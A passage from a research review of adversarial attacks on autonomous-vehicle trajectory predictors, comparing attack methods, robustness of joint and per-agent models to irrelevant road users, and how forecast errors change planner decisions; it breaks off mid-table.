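With realistic limits, the search attack did almost no damage. It raised the ADE of AgentFormer with a map from 1.83 m to only 1.88 m, compared with 2.34 m under the original limits. AdvDO did much more damage than the search attack under realistic limits, so the search method also matters. The difference is probably because the search attack shrinks the whole alteration whenever a single step breaks a limit, while AdvDO adjusts the controls step by step.

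Positions recorded half a second apart give little information about how a car accelerated between them. AdvDO therefore reconstructs a denser path through those positions, then alters the controls that produce it. Cao and colleagues showed 50 of the resulting paths to five licensed drivers, who on average thought about two of the paths broke traffic rules.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SA-Attack*, object that AdvDO's paths drift away from the original, which leaves an unnatural jump where the recorded future begins. They first search for a path that misleads the model, with a 1 m limit on each shift as the only restriction. A simulated car then follows this path by steering towards a point ahead of it, which is further away at higher speeds. The car's own path changes curvature smoothly and ends at the first recorded position after the history.

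No SA-Attack path in the paper's tests had an acceleration above 1.8 m/s², while about 10% of the search attack's paths exceeded 6 m/s², roughly the most an ordinary car can manage. But SA-Attack appears to space its positions evenly along the path, which would make the speed nearly constant. If the original car was braking, its speed might then jump where the altered path meets the original one, even though its position does not.

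### Drivable paths that still cause large errors

SA-Attack raised ADE by 120% and FDE by 82% on average, so an attack limited to smooth driving can still do harm. Li and colleagues tested DTP-Attack on the same models and datasets as SA-Attack, using 100 scenes from each dataset. The models' errors before the attack were also the same. The table gives the ADE in metres.

| Model and dataset | No attack | SA-Attack | DTP-Attack |
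|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++, nuScenes | 4.34 | 7.43 | 8.27 |
| GRIP++, Apolloscape | 1.66 | 3.93 | 4.68 |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 3.84 | 7.31 | 8.15 |
| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 1.00 | 4.28 | 4.23 |
| Trajectron++ with map, nuScenes | 1.99 | 5.34 | 4.05 |

Unlike SA-Attack, which needs full access to the model, DTP-Attack needs only the model's outputs. It uses them to check whether the error exceeds a preset amount (for ADE, 7.5 m on nuScenes and 3.5 m on Apolloscape). It starts with an alteration that passes this check, then shrinks it by repeatedly moving sideways to explore other successful alterations and forwards to get closer to the original path. In one example, the alteration shrank from 9.48 m to 1.20 m after 24 queries and to 0.29 m after about 2,000. The main experiments allowed 1,000 queries per scene, and the average alteration was between 0.12 m and 0.45 m.

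To fake a manoeuvre, DTP-Attack had to shift the forecast by at least 2 m sideways or 3 m forwards or backwards. An attempt counted as a success only if the path also passed the check with the vehicle model, and success rates ranged from 41% to 81%. Li and colleagues give no such success rate for the attacks on ADE, so it is unclear whether all the paths behind the ADE figures were drivable. They also compare every forecast with the recorded future, so the problem of unreachable futures remains.

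The strongest evidence that a drivable attack can do serious damage comes from *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, a follow-up by some of the researchers behind the 2025 study. It is mainly about a defence, but it also reports how the 2025 method affects undefended models. Besides L-GAP, it uses rounD, a set of recordings from German roundabouts, where the adversarial car enters in front of the ego vehicle. The table shows the ADE for three limits on how far the attack may move the car.

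| Model and dataset | No attack | Limit 0.25 m | Limit 0.5 m | Limit 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 m | 0.663 m | 0.844 m | 2.057 m |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 m | 1.867 m | 2.262 m | 2.952 m |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 m | 4.989 m | 5.562 m | 6.335 m |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 m | 0.655 m | 0.654 m | 0.747 m |

On the roundabouts, shifts of at most 25 cm multiplied Trajectron++'s error by 43 but raised ADAPT's by 22%. The 2025 result of 0.250 m therefore does not hold for other traffic, even with the same model.

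ADAPT's robustness on rounD should not be credited to joint prediction, because the study uses ADAPT to forecast only the adversarial car and explicitly excludes models that predict all agents at once. On L-GAP, ADAPT's error also rose by more metres than Trajectron++'s under every limit. An experiment on only one of these datasets could have made either model look more robust, depending on which was chosen.

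### Hiding a collision

Schumann and colleagues hide a collision by searching for a future path on which the turning car hits the ego vehicle, and for an altered history that leaves the model's forecast nearly unchanged. When the attack altered control inputs, about 72% of the resulting paths led to a collision, but only 1.8% of the model's sampled forecasts contained one, compared with 1.5% before the attack. The forecast covers 1.2 seconds, so the ego vehicle would have hardly any time to react.

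The attack moved past positions by no more than 5 to 7 cm on average, and the forecasts matched the recorded turn about as accurately as they did without an attack. These tests did not require the car's future path to stay near the recorded one, so the car did not have to complete that turn.

Because the history changes so little, the result may mostly show that a driver can approach normally and then steer into someone. No forecast based on past movement can rule that out, so this would be a limit of prediction in general. A simple control would change only the future path. If about 72% of those paths also led to a collision, altering the history would add nothing. Schumann and colleagues do not report such a test.

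### Scoring the forecasts for other road users

If car A actually drives the altered path, a nearby road user B may react to it, so the movements recorded for B after that point are no longer a reliable standard for judging B's forecast.

Suppose that the oncoming car at the intersection really creeps forward, and that the pedestrian therefore stands 0.5 m further back than in the recording. One model keeps its original forecast for the pedestrian, which matched the recording exactly, and another anticipates the step back:

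| Forecast for the pedestrian | Error against the recording | Error against the pedestrian's real response |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.5 m further back | 0.5 m | 0 m |

Scoring forecasts against the recording favours models that ignore the car. If joint models respond more to other road users than per-agent models do, this scoring could make joint models look more vulnerable even when their forecasts are better.

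The size of B's response limits how misleading the score can be. Let Y_B be B's recorded future, Y′_B what B would do after A's altered driving, and Ŷ′_B the forecast for B under attack. Then

| ‖Ŷ′_B − Y_B‖ − ‖Ŷ′_B − Y′_B‖ | ≤ ‖Y_B − Y′_B‖

The measured error can therefore differ from the real error by at most the distance between B's recorded future and B's real response. In AdvDO, the error for the other agents rose by 0.1 to 0.2 m on average. Real responses of that size could explain the whole rise, so the rise does not prove that the models made mistakes.

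If A had really driven differently for two seconds, B might already have begun to brake or swerve, which would change B's history too. An attack that alters only A's history therefore gives the model a combination of movements that might never occur in traffic. This problem should be smaller with the 1.2 seconds of history in L-GAP than with the five seconds in Argoverse 2, because B has less time to react.

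Cao and colleagues estimated how much the attacked car influences the plans of nearby agents. Their estimate changed by 1.12 for the weaker version of AdvDO, 1.34 for the stronger one and 2.33 for the search attack. We can use these values to compare the attacks, but they don't measure how many metres B would move, which the inequality requires.

### What a valid test of spread needs

A reactive simulator could supply the missing future by letting A drive the altered path from the start while a behaviour model controls everyone else. B's past and future would then both fit A's movements. In AdvDO's tests with a planner, Cao and colleagues instead replayed the other road users' recorded paths. The simulator's weak point is the behaviour model, which may make the same errors as the predictor under test if the two are similar.

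An experiment with people in a driving simulator would give a more independent answer. L-GAP has part of the necessary set-up, but a person drove the turning car while software drove the ego vehicle straight ahead at constant speed. To test how far an attack spreads, people would need to drive the other cars and react to a vehicle that follows an altered path.

Another option is to make changes so small that B would not respond to them. Shifts of 5 to 7 cm, as in the hidden-collision attack, are probably hard for another driver to notice. But even brief braking switches on the brake lights, so the test would have to limit changes in acceleration as well as position, and leave A's current position and speed unchanged. B's recorded future would then remain a reasonable standard, but the test would provide little evidence about larger changes.

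Recorded data are already suitable for studying attacks that falsify only what the ego vehicle perceives, such as the lidar attack by Lou and colleagues. B has nothing to react to, so its recorded future remains correct as long as the ego vehicle drives as it did in the recording. The false track also does not have to be drivable, although the ego vehicle's software might reject one with impossible accelerations.

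Researchers can also measure how far B's forecast moves without knowing B's true future, which they need only to decide whether the movement was a mistake.

Schumann and colleagues do not measure whether an attack spreads to other road users. In their scenes, Trajectron++ receives only the histories of the turning car and the ego vehicle, so there is no third road user whose forecast could change. To measure spread, researchers could apply the same limits on control inputs and future paths to busier scenes and record the forecasts for all the other road users.

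## Do joint models react more to road users who do not matter?

The most direct comparison available is *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which tested two versions of Scene Transformer with the same architecture, one trained with the per-agent loss and one with the joint loss. The researchers deleted road users from recorded Waymo scenes and measured how much the forecast for the ego vehicle changed. The joint model's forecast changed about twice as much as the per-agent model's when the deleted road users had not influenced the ego vehicle's driver, and also when they had.

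The main difficulty with altering an agent's history is that nobody knows how other drivers would have reacted to the change. Deleting an agent that had no influence on the ego vehicle's driver avoids this difficulty, because the ego vehicle's recorded path is still the right standard for judging its forecast.

### Who counts as mattering

Roelofs and colleagues call an agent causal if its presence would influence a human driver in any way, and non-causal otherwise. Five people labelled each scene in Waymo's validation data, using 20-second recordings. They were told to mark doubtful cases as causal, and an agent counted as causal if any of the five marked it. About 24% of the causal agents were marked by only one person. This inclusive rule reduces the risk of deleting an agent that matters.

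On average, 13% of the agents in a scene were causal. Causal agents were an average of 28.4 m from the ego vehicle, compared with 49.4 m for all agents. Cyclists were more likely to be causal than cars or pedestrians, perhaps because cyclists usually share the road with the ego vehicle, while many cars are parked and many pedestrians stay on the pavement.

The labels cover only influence on the ego vehicle, because the recordings come from its own sensors. The experiment therefore tests only the forecast for the ego vehicle.

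### Justified and spurious influence

A non-causal agent's history can still improve a forecast, as with the two cars that brake side by side for the same traffic light. Deleting one car removes evidence that the light has changed, so even an ideal model without data on the light might change its forecast for the other car.

Roelofs and colleagues set a stricter standard. In their notation, f is the true relation between a scene X and the path Y that the driver takes, and ΔX is a deletion. The deletion is non-causal if

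f(X + ΔX) = f(X) = Y

and a model f̂ is robust if its forecast also stays the same, f̂(X + ΔX) = f̂(X), for every such deletion. This is a reasonable demand on a model that can get the same information elsewhere. The models in the experiment received a detailed map and the traffic signals, so they had less need to infer either from other cars.

An influence is spurious if the model relies on a pattern that happens to hold in its training data but has no bearing on the driver's choice, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. Some forecasts also suggest that the models were inferring the road's position from other cars. In one scene, after the non-causal agents were removed, MultiPath++ forecast that the ego vehicle might turn right in the middle of a straight road.

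An attacker can exploit justified links as well as spurious ones:

| Why A's history affects the forecast for B | Useful in normal traffic? | Should B's forecast change if an attacker drives A differently? | Should it change if only A's observed track is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B reacts to A | Yes | Yes | No |
| A and B react to the same traffic light | Yes, if the model does not know the state of the light | No | No |
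| Coincidence in the training data | No | No | No |

### What the deletions changed

The experiment used minADE with six trajectories, averaged over forecasts of three, five and eight seconds. Deleting all non-causal agents made MultiPath++ more accurate in 43% of scenes, so improvements cancel much of the damage in an ordinary average. Roelofs and colleagues therefore measured the average size of the change in each scene, whatever its direction:

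Abs(Δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ |minADE after the deletion in scene i − minADE before it|

If the error rises from 0.2 m to 0.5 m in one scene and falls from 0.6 m to 0.3 m in another, the average error stays at 0.4 m, but Abs(Δ) is 0.3 m.

The table shows the effect of deleting all non-causal agents. Some models were trained to forecast only the ego vehicle, and others to forecast all agents. The joint and per-agent losses are the same when there is only one agent to forecast, so only the last two rows compare the two designs.

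| Model | Learned to forecast | minADE before | minADE after | Abs(Δ) | Abs(Δ) as a share of minADE before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | Ego vehicle | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 37.5% |
| Wayformer | Ego vehicle | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m | 25.7% |
| Scene Transformer | Ego vehicle | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m | 26.8% |
| MultiPath++ | All agents | 0.900 m | 0.945 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% |
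| Scene Transformer, per-agent | All agents | 0.305 m | 0.328 m | 0.081 m | 26.6% |
| Scene Transformer, joint | All agents | 0.493 m | 0.504 m | 0.170 m | 34.5% |

The joint version's error changed by more, both in metres and as a share of its original error. The 34.5% is the size of the typical change, whether the error rose or fell. The joint version's average error rose by only 2%, compared with 8% for the per-agent version.

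The two columns together show how much the forecasts improved and worsened. For the joint version, the total change of 0.170 m and net rise of 0.011 m imply that increases in error contributed about 0.09 m and decreases about 0.08 m. For the per-agent version, increases contributed 0.05 m and decreases 0.03 m. Deleting irrelevant road users therefore improved the joint version's forecasts almost as much as it worsened them.

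Other accuracy measures show the same pattern. The joint version's minFDE barely changed, from 1.170 m to 1.176 m, while the per-agent version's rose from 0.622 m to 0.674 m. The miss rate fell slightly for the joint version, from 28.3% to 28.0%, and rose from 9.8% to 11.1% for the per-agent version. Improvement in some scenes doesn't help a planner that has to act on a bad forecast in another, so Abs(Δ) is still the better measure of unwanted influence.

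The choice of network mattered about as much as the form of the output. When trained to forecast only the ego vehicle, the per-agent model MultiPath++ had a larger relative change than the joint Scene Transformer. The change was at most 0.1 m in most scenes, but it exceeded 1 m in some and occasionally reached 8 m.

### Does joint training draw attention to the wrong agents?

Roelofs and colleagues had not expected the per-agent version to be more robust. They suggest that modelling agents jointly makes the network pay more attention to non-causal agents. This is plausible because only the joint loss rewards the network for making the ego vehicle's path consistent with everyone else's in each scene mode.

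If joint training made the model attend more to non-causal agents in particular, the gap between the two versions should be widest when those agents are removed. Three further deletions test this. The first removed the causal agents, the second removed an equal number of non-causal agents, and the third removed every agent that stayed within about 10 cm of the same spot.

| Deleted agents | Abs(Δ), joint | Abs(Δ), per-agent | Joint divided by per-agent |
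|---|---|---|---|
| All causal | 0.207 m | 0.091 m | 2.3 |
| All non-causal | 0.170 m | 0.081 m | 2.1 |
| Equal number of non-causal | 0.051 m | 0.025 m | 2.0 |
| All stationary | 0.118 m | 0.063 m | 1.9 |

The joint and per-agent versions differed most in their reactions to causal agents. Deleting causal agents changed the joint version's error 4.1 times as much as deleting the same number of non-causal ones, compared with 3.6 times for the per-agent version. The joint version therefore separated the two groups slightly better. The results fit the simpler explanation that the joint version reacts more to all agents.

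The gap between the joint and per-agent versions for non-causal agents is much smaller under a measure that does not use the recorded path. This measure is the shortest distance between any of the six trajectories predicted before the deletion and any of the six predicted after it. Deleting non-causal agents gave 0.156 m for the joint version and 0.140 m for the per-agent version. Deleting causal agents gave 0.195 m and 0.141 m. Because the measure counts only the closest of the 36 pairs, a model could change five of its six trajectories completely and still score zero.

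### Other explanations for the gap

The joint version was less accurate to begin with, and less accurate models may have less stable forecasts. Dividing the change in each version's forecasts by its original error reduces the gap from a factor of 2.1 to 1.3, but this assumes that the change grows in proportion to the error.

An experiment with different amounts of training data suggests that Abs(Δ) can grow faster than minADE. When MultiPath++ was trained on only 10% of the data, its minADE was 36% higher than with all the data, and its Abs(Δ) was twice as large, at 0.448 m instead of 0.226 m. The joint Scene Transformer's minADE was 62% higher than the per-agent version's, and its Abs(Δ) was 2.1 times as large. The joint model's lower accuracy could therefore explain the whole gap in Abs(Δ). The comparison is loose, because a shortage of data is a different cause of error from a harder task.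 Even if lower accuracy does explain the gap, joint prediction could still be the underlying cause, since the joint task probably makes the model less accurate.

Sharing a few modes among all agents could also produce the gap, even if the network's beliefs about the ego vehicle never change. Suppose that the ego vehicle will go straight with probability 0.8 or turn right with probability 0.2. A distant car will independently go or wait, each with probability 0.5. If a joint model can output only its two most likely scenes, the ego vehicle goes straight in both:

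| Scene | Probability | Output before the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle goes straight, distant car goes | 0.4 | Yes |
| Ego vehicle goes straight, distant car waits | 0.4 | Yes |
| Ego vehicle turns right, distant car goes | 0.1 | No |
| Ego vehicle turns right, distant car waits | 0.1 | No |

Deleting the distant car leaves only two possible scenes, and the model can output both. If the driver turned right, minADE drops sharply, even though the probability of a right turn is still 0.2. A per-agent model with two modes would output both paths with or without the distant car.

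This would explain why deletion so often helped the joint Scene Transformer. The effect is probably weaker in practice than in the example, because a parked car has only one likely future and takes up no extra modes. Ngiam and colleagues also report that the original Scene Transformer's loss covered only two to eight agents per Waymo scene. Training both versions with many more modes would test the explanation, since the gap should shrink if it is right.

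Deleting most of the agents also creates unusually empty scenes, which may have been rare in the training data. Roelofs and colleagues suggest this may be why all their models were sensitive to the deletions. Their results support this explanation, because deleting fewer non-causal agents had much less effect. But even in these fuller scenes, the joint version's change was twice the per-agent version's, so emptiness does not explain the difference between the designs.

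Chance differences between training runs might also explain the gap, because the study reports no repeated runs for this comparison. When Jost and colleagues trained two other predictors five times each, the relative change after deleting non-causal agents had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points for one and 0.4 for the other. If Scene Transformer varies by similar amounts, chance is unlikely to explain the eight-point gap.

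### Were the deleted agents really irrelevant?

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* that the benchmark gives a biased picture of robustness. One objection is that the labellers did not have to mark agents that affect the ego vehicle only through other agents, such as the pedestrian at the intersection, who affects it through the oncoming driver. In a queue of five cars ahead of the ego vehicle, labellers had to mark only the nearest. Some of the deleted agents may therefore have mattered, in which case the forecast should have changed.

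Rahimi and colleagues also object to deleting many agents at once. If two people stand in front of a car, removing only one doesn't let the car drive on, but removing both does. In a simulation of walking pedestrians, they found that a person often changed course when more than two neighbours were removed, even though each neighbour was non-causal when removed alone.

This second objection is weaker against human labels than against a test that removes one agent at a time, because a person who sees two pedestrians blocking the car would probably mark both. Roelofs and colleagues mention this situation as a reason for using human judgement.

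Neither objection explains the gap between the two versions of Scene Transformer, because both versions were tested on the same scenes and labels. The gap also appeared when the stationary agents were deleted, which requires no labels. Label errors could still exaggerate the gap, since the joint version reacts more strongly to agents who do matter.

To get reliable labels, Rahimi and colleagues ran their simulation with and without each neighbour. They then compared how far one person's path really moved with how far the forecast moved:

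error = |distance between the two forecasts − distance between the two simulated paths|

Across six predictors, the average error was between 0.024 and 0.049 for non-causal neighbours and between 0.33 and 0.72 for causal ones. The paper concludes that existing models are already partly robust to irrelevant agents, and that their main weakness is underestimating the influence of relevant ones, especially when that influence passes through another agent.

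The low errors for non-causal neighbours are only partly reassuring, because a model that ignored everybody would have zero error on them, and these models tended to react too little to causal neighbours. The results are consistent with the Waymo experiment, in which deleting a few non-causal agents had little effect. They are not evidence about joint prediction, because each model forecast a single path for a single person.

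### Later tests of the same sensitivity

Jost and colleagues repeated the Waymo deletions on two more recent per-agent models, MTR and EDA. Deleting non-causal agents changed MTR's error by 12.7% and EDA's by 17.0%, while deleting causal agents changed them by 61.7% and 72.7%. The gap was much smaller for the per-agent Scene Transformer, whose error changed by 26.6% for non-causal agents and 29.7% for causal ones. The studies used different amounts of training data, so the improvement may not come from the newer architectures alone.

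The delet ​ion figures show that MTR depends far more on causal agents than on non-causal ones, even though there are fewer causal agents. This complicates another of their findings. Using Shapley values, they found that causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to improve MTR's forecasts, and that non-causal agents did so about as often as chance. They take this as evidence that the model does not prioritize the agents that matter. Taken together, the results suggest that MTR responds most to the right road users, but that this does not always make its forecasts more accurate.

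The joint model, BeTop, was not tested with the causal labels. Its test kept only the agents that had improved its forecasts, which lowered its minADE by 8%. The same selection lowered the error of MTR and EDA by about 1%. Unhelpful agents might disturb a joint model more, but two per-agent models on nuScenes improved by 7% and 9%, and BeTop's test also differed in using pairs of interacting agents and a joint error measure. The selection relies on the recorded future, so no car could make it while driving.

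*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that uses the deletions in a harder test. It holds out the 15% of Waymo scenes with the most non-causal agents and deletes those agents. The models train on the remaining scenes, with no agents deleted. The table shows how much their errors rose from ordinary validation scenes to the scenes with deletions.

| Model | Rise in minADE | Rise in minFDE |
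|---|---|---|
| Scene Transformer | 35% | 23% |
| AutoBot | 30% | 27% |
| MTR | 24% | 21% |
| Wayformer | 23% | 21% |
| Simple model without map or other agents | 6% | 12% |

The simple model uses only the ego vehicle's own history, so the deletions cannot affect its forecasts. Its errors rose because the ego vehicle's path was harder to predict in these scenes. That difficulty could also account for about half of the other models' rise in minFDE, and less of their rise in minADE. Scene Transformer and AutoBot, which had the largest increases, can both produce joint forecasts, but Navarro and colleagues do not specify whether they trained the joint or per-agent forms, so the ranking is not evidence about how the two designs compare.

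*Beyond Simulation* (2025) examines influence in the other direction, from the ego vehicle to the traffic around it. It tests learned traffic simulators, including on the agents that are causal to the ego vehicle. In many scenes, top-ranking simulators did well when they controlled every road user but failed when the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path. A model that generates consistent scenes can therefore still fail when one road user is outside its control.

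Researchers have also tried to reduce the influence of irrelevant agents. Some drop a portion of them during training, while *Curb Your Attention* (2024) has the network learn which agents affect which. None of these later studies repeats the comparison between joint and per-agent versions of the same network.

### From deleted agents to an attack

An attacker usually controls one road user, while the main deletion removed most of the agents in a scene. Even the smaller deletion often removed several agents, and it changed the joint version's error by only 0.051 m. This evidence suggests that a typical change to one irrelevant agent would have little effect on the forecast for the ego vehicle.

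An attacker searches for the change that does the most damage, but the deletions were not chosen that way. Against one of the pedestrian models, a targeted search caused five times as many predicted collisions as random noise. We cannot infer from the deletion results how much damage a similar search would do to the joint and per-agent versions of Scene Transformer.

Deleting an agent also differs from making it appear to behave strangely. Deleting a parked car may not change the forecast. But if a lidar attack makes the car appear to pull out, a good model should forecast that the ego vehicle will brake. Robustness to deletion doesn't protect a model against this attack, because the false movement makes an irrelevant road user seem to matter.

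The causal labels would allow a more direct test. Researchers could take one non-causal agent, such as a car far behind the ego vehicle, and search for the shift in its past positions, of at most 1 m, that most increases the error in the ego vehicle's predicted path. As long as the car remained irrelevant to the driver, the prediction could still be scored against the ego vehicle's recorded path. Running the same search on both versions of Scene Transformer would show whether the joint version is also easier to mislead through a single road user.

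## When does a spread error change how the ego vehicle drives?

An error in the forecast for another road user changes how the ego vehicle drives only if it makes the planner choose a different path. It becomes dangerous only if the planner keeps to that path until it is too late to correct. Many errors don't change the planner's choice. If an attack moves a distant pedestrian's predicted position from 30 m to 31 m from the road, the best path will almost certainly stay the same. But when the planner rates braking and driving on about equally, a small change in one probability can change which it chooses.

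### How planners use forecasts

Many planners generate candidate paths for the ego vehicle, score each one and choose the path with the lowest score. The score rises with the risk of a collision, and usually also with delay, harsh braking and departures from the lane. An attack that raises every candidate's score by the same amount therefore doesn't change the choice.

To calculate the risk of a collision, a planner that uses per-agent forecasts can check a candidate path against each mode of each agent separately. If the forecasts are joint, it can instead check the path against each scene mode as a whole and weight the result by that mode's score.

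Simpler planners use only the most likely future. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, point out that the usual error measures, minADE and minFDE, don't suit these planners, because both score only the most accurate of several predicted futures, which may not be the most likely one.

Other drivers also react to the ego vehicle. Ego-conditioned prediction accounts for this by giving the model a candidate path for the ego vehicle as an extra input, as Trajectron++ allows. The software forecasts how the other agents would respond to each candidate, then picks the one with the best predicted outcome. According to Wang and colleagues, this can improve planning, but the computing time grows with the number of candidates.

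Two planners, DTPP and IJP, reduce the time needed to compare candidate plans for the ego vehicle. DTPP arranges the candidates in a tree, processes the whole tree at once and drops unpromising branches, which cuts the running time by nearly half. IJP starts from a single joint forecast, then adjusts everyone's paths together for each of several ways the ego vehicle could pass the others. Both planners still depend on road users' observed histories, so one altered history can distort the comparison between all the candidates.

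### When the combination of forecasts matters

A planner doesn't always need joint forecasts. Suppose that the cost of a path τ is a sum of separate costs cⱼ, one for each agent j. Its expected value is then

E[Σⱼ cⱼ(τ, Yⱼ)] = Σⱼ E[cⱼ(τ, Yⱼ)]

The right-hand side uses only each agent's own distribution, so if a joint model and a per-agent model give every agent the same probabilities, this planner will choose the same path with either. The difference between the models matters when the cost depends on what several agents do together, or when the car can wait to see which scene develops.

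Suppose cars A and B are waiting side by side at an exit wide enough for only one car. A would pull into the left lane of the road ahead, and B into the right. As in the earlier gap example, A goes first with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45. One lane stays free in either case, so the ego vehicle can keep its speed for another second and then take that lane.

A planner with joint forecasts can find this plan, because it works in both scenes. A planner that multiplies per-agent probabilities assigns a probability of about 0.25 to a scene in which both cars pull out and block the road, so it may brake for something that cannot happen. Konstantinidis and colleagues warn that this can lead to needlessly hard braking and overly cautious driving. They also warn of unsafe plans.

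An attack can affect a planner that uses joint probabilities without affecting one that multiplies per-agent probabilities. In the earlier example of two pedestrians, the attack raised the probability that somebody would be on the crosswalk from 0.5 to 1, but left each pedestrian's own probability of crossing at 0.5. A planner that multiplies per-agent probabilities would calculate 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 both before and after the attack. The attack would not change its plan, although its estimate would be wrong both times.

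### One wrong forecast in four planners

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches an intersection without traffic lights. Car A, which the attacker drives, comes from the opposite direction, and car C comes from a side road. A will go straight, and C will cross the ego vehicle's path. With or without the attack, the model gives A a 0.6 probability of going straight and a 0.4 probability of turning. But the attack lowers C's predicted probability of crossing from 0.8 to 0.1. A study that measured only the prediction error for A would find no effect.

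If the penalty is 100 for a collision and 5 for braking, the planner should brake whenever the probability that C crosses is above 0.05. The table shows what four planners would do.

| What the planner uses | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Only the top forecast for each agent | C crosses, so it brakes | C yields, so it drives on |
| All modes of each agent | Expected collision cost 80, so it brakes | Expected collision cost 10, so it brakes |
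| The two most likely scenes | C crosses in both, so it brakes | C yields in both, so it drives on |
| Forecasts that assume the ego vehicle drives on | Expected collision cost 60, so it brakes | Expected collision cost 3, so it drives on |

The planner that weighs all modes of each agent still brakes, because a 10% risk of a collision is too high. The planner with two scenes doesn't account for this risk, because the model keeps only the two most likely scenes. After the attack, C yields in both of them, and A either goes straight on (0.54) or turns (0.36). The model drops the scenes in which C crosses, which have probabilities of only 0.06 and 0.04.

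The two remaining scenes are also plausible, since nobody collides in either of them. A check for contradictions between the forecasts would find nothing wrong, so the planner could use a scene that omits a danger and have no sign of the error.

In the last row, the model predicts that C is more likely to wait if the ego vehicle enters the intersection. C's predicted probability of crossing falls from 0.6 before the attack to 0.03 after it. This may be a good forecast if C's driver is watching the ego vehicle, but otherwise it depends on a reaction that will not happen.

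These numbers are invented, and different numbers could change the ranking. With four scene modes, the joint model would keep the scenes in which C crosses, and the planner would brake. If the attack lowered C's probability of crossing to 0.03 in the per-agent model, the second planner would drive on too. How a planner handles unlikely futures can therefore matter as much as the choice between per-agent and joint prediction.

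An attack can also easily cause needless braking in a planner that brakes at a risk of 5%. If C were going to yield and the model predicted a 0.01 probability of crossing, the attack would only have to raise that probability to 0.06. To hide a car that is about to cross, it would have to push a high probability below 0.05. Causing a needless stop should therefore take a smaller change in probability than hiding a danger, at least against a cautious planner.

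The false forecast also becomes harder to sustain over time, because C's own history is genuine. If C keeps its speed as it nears the intersection, its history becomes less consistent with the forecast that it will yield. The ego vehicle can still brake if the predictor corrects the forecast early enough.

### AdvDO's tests with two planners

Cao and colleagues connected a trajectory predictor to two planners and ran the AdvDO attack on 150 nuScenes scenes. The first planner is rule-based and keeps the ego vehicle in the middle of its lane. The second samples a range of paths and uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises the car's next few movements. They built the second planner because the rule-based one has too few paths to choose from and cannot dodge oncoming traffic.

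In one set of tests, the ego vehicle made a six-second plan and followed it to the end. In the other, it made a new plan every half second, and the attack had to mislead six forecasts in a row.

| Planner | New plans | Scenes with a collision | Scenes in which the ego vehicle left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | None | 26 of 150 | Not possible by design |
| Rule-based | Every 0.5 s | 12 of 150 | Not possible by design |
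| MPC | None | 10 of 150 | 43 of 150 |
| MPC | Every 0.5 s | 7 of 150 | 23 of 150 |

With replanning, collisions fell by more than half for the rule-based planner and by 30% for the MPC planner. This fits the idea that a wrong forecast does less harm when the car can correct its plan. But the attack was also harder to carry out in these tests, so replanning may not account for the whole drop. The MPC planner had fewer collisions than the rule-based planner, but it left the road far more often than it collided, probably because its wider choice of paths includes some that lead off the road.

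Cao and colleagues don't report how often the planners failed without an attack, so the 43 departures from the road may include scenes in which the MPC planner would have left the road anyway. A test without an attack is particularly important for predictors that draw random samples. Wang and colleagues cite work in which repeated sampling made the forecasts swing back and forth between time steps and noticeably worsened planning.

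The other cars also replayed their recorded movements, whatever the ego vehicle did. In one published example, the attack makes the ego vehicle stop, and the car behind runs into it. A real driver might have braked in time, so the collision count may include crashes that would not happen in traffic. The needless stop is still a fault, because it creates a risk that depends on how the driver behind reacts.

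The tests also don't show how much of the damage came from spread. The attack aimed at the forecasts for all agents at once, and the results don't identify which wrong forecast caused each failure. A simulator could separate the causes by running every scene four times:

| Forecast for the attacked car | Forecasts for the others | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Without attack | Without attack | The planner fails anyway |
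| Under attack | Without attack | The error for the attacked car is enough |
| Without attack | Under attack | The spread alone is enough |
| Under attack | Under attack | The whole attack succeeds |

If only the last run ended in a crash, both errors would be needed to cause it. The test would need no new attack, but the software would have to replace the forecasts each time the planner ran. With a joint model, the replacement could also combine forecasts that don't fit together, so the test would work best with a planner that checks agents one by one.

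### Measuring errors by their effect on the plan

Running a planner on every forecast gives a direct answer, but the answer depends on the planner. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, propose a measure that avoids choosing one. They learn a cost function from the way people drive and calculate how strongly the cost responds to a small change in each agent's predicted position. This response is the agent's sensitivity gₐ, and it determines how much the agent's error counts:

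planning-aware ADE = (1/N) Σₐ f(gₐ) × ADEₐ

The function f turns the sensitivity into a weight. In one version, the weight is 1 plus any amount by which the sensitivity at the predicted position exceeds the sensitivity at the true one. The same method works for FDE and other measures.

Their main example is a simulated head-on encounter with two equally inaccurate forecasts for the oncoming vehicle. One forecast veers into the ego vehicle's path and has a sensitivity of 0.90. The other veers away and has a sensitivity of 0.21. The true path has a sensitivity of 0.57, so the weights are 1.33 and 1. By this formula, the dangerous-looking forecast has an error a third higher than the other one. (Ivanovic and Pavone give the difference as 25%, which is how much lower the other error is.)

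The cost function was learned from 128 nuScenes scenes with human drivers. The agents that influenced the plan most were often not the closest ones, since people on the pavement may be near the car without affecting it. Among vehicles, Trajectron++'s top forecasts were most accurate for those that influenced the plan most. Averaging accuracy over all vehicles can therefore make a predictor look less useful for planning than it is.

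The nuScenes cost function responds only weakly to forecasts. Adding the term for predicted positions reduced the largest gap between the calculated path and the human driver's from 0.63 m to 0.59 m in one direction and from 0.70 m to 0.66 m in the other. The learned weight on current closeness to another agent was also about 49 times the weight on predicted closeness. The two terms measure distance differently, so the weights are not strictly comparable, but the cost function probably reacts much more to other agents' current positions than to their predicted ones.

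Cao and colleagues applied planning-aware metrics to AdvDO. The table compares how much the ordinary and planning-aware errors rose for the versions with a map.

| Model | ADE | Planning-aware ADE | FDE | Planning-aware FDE |
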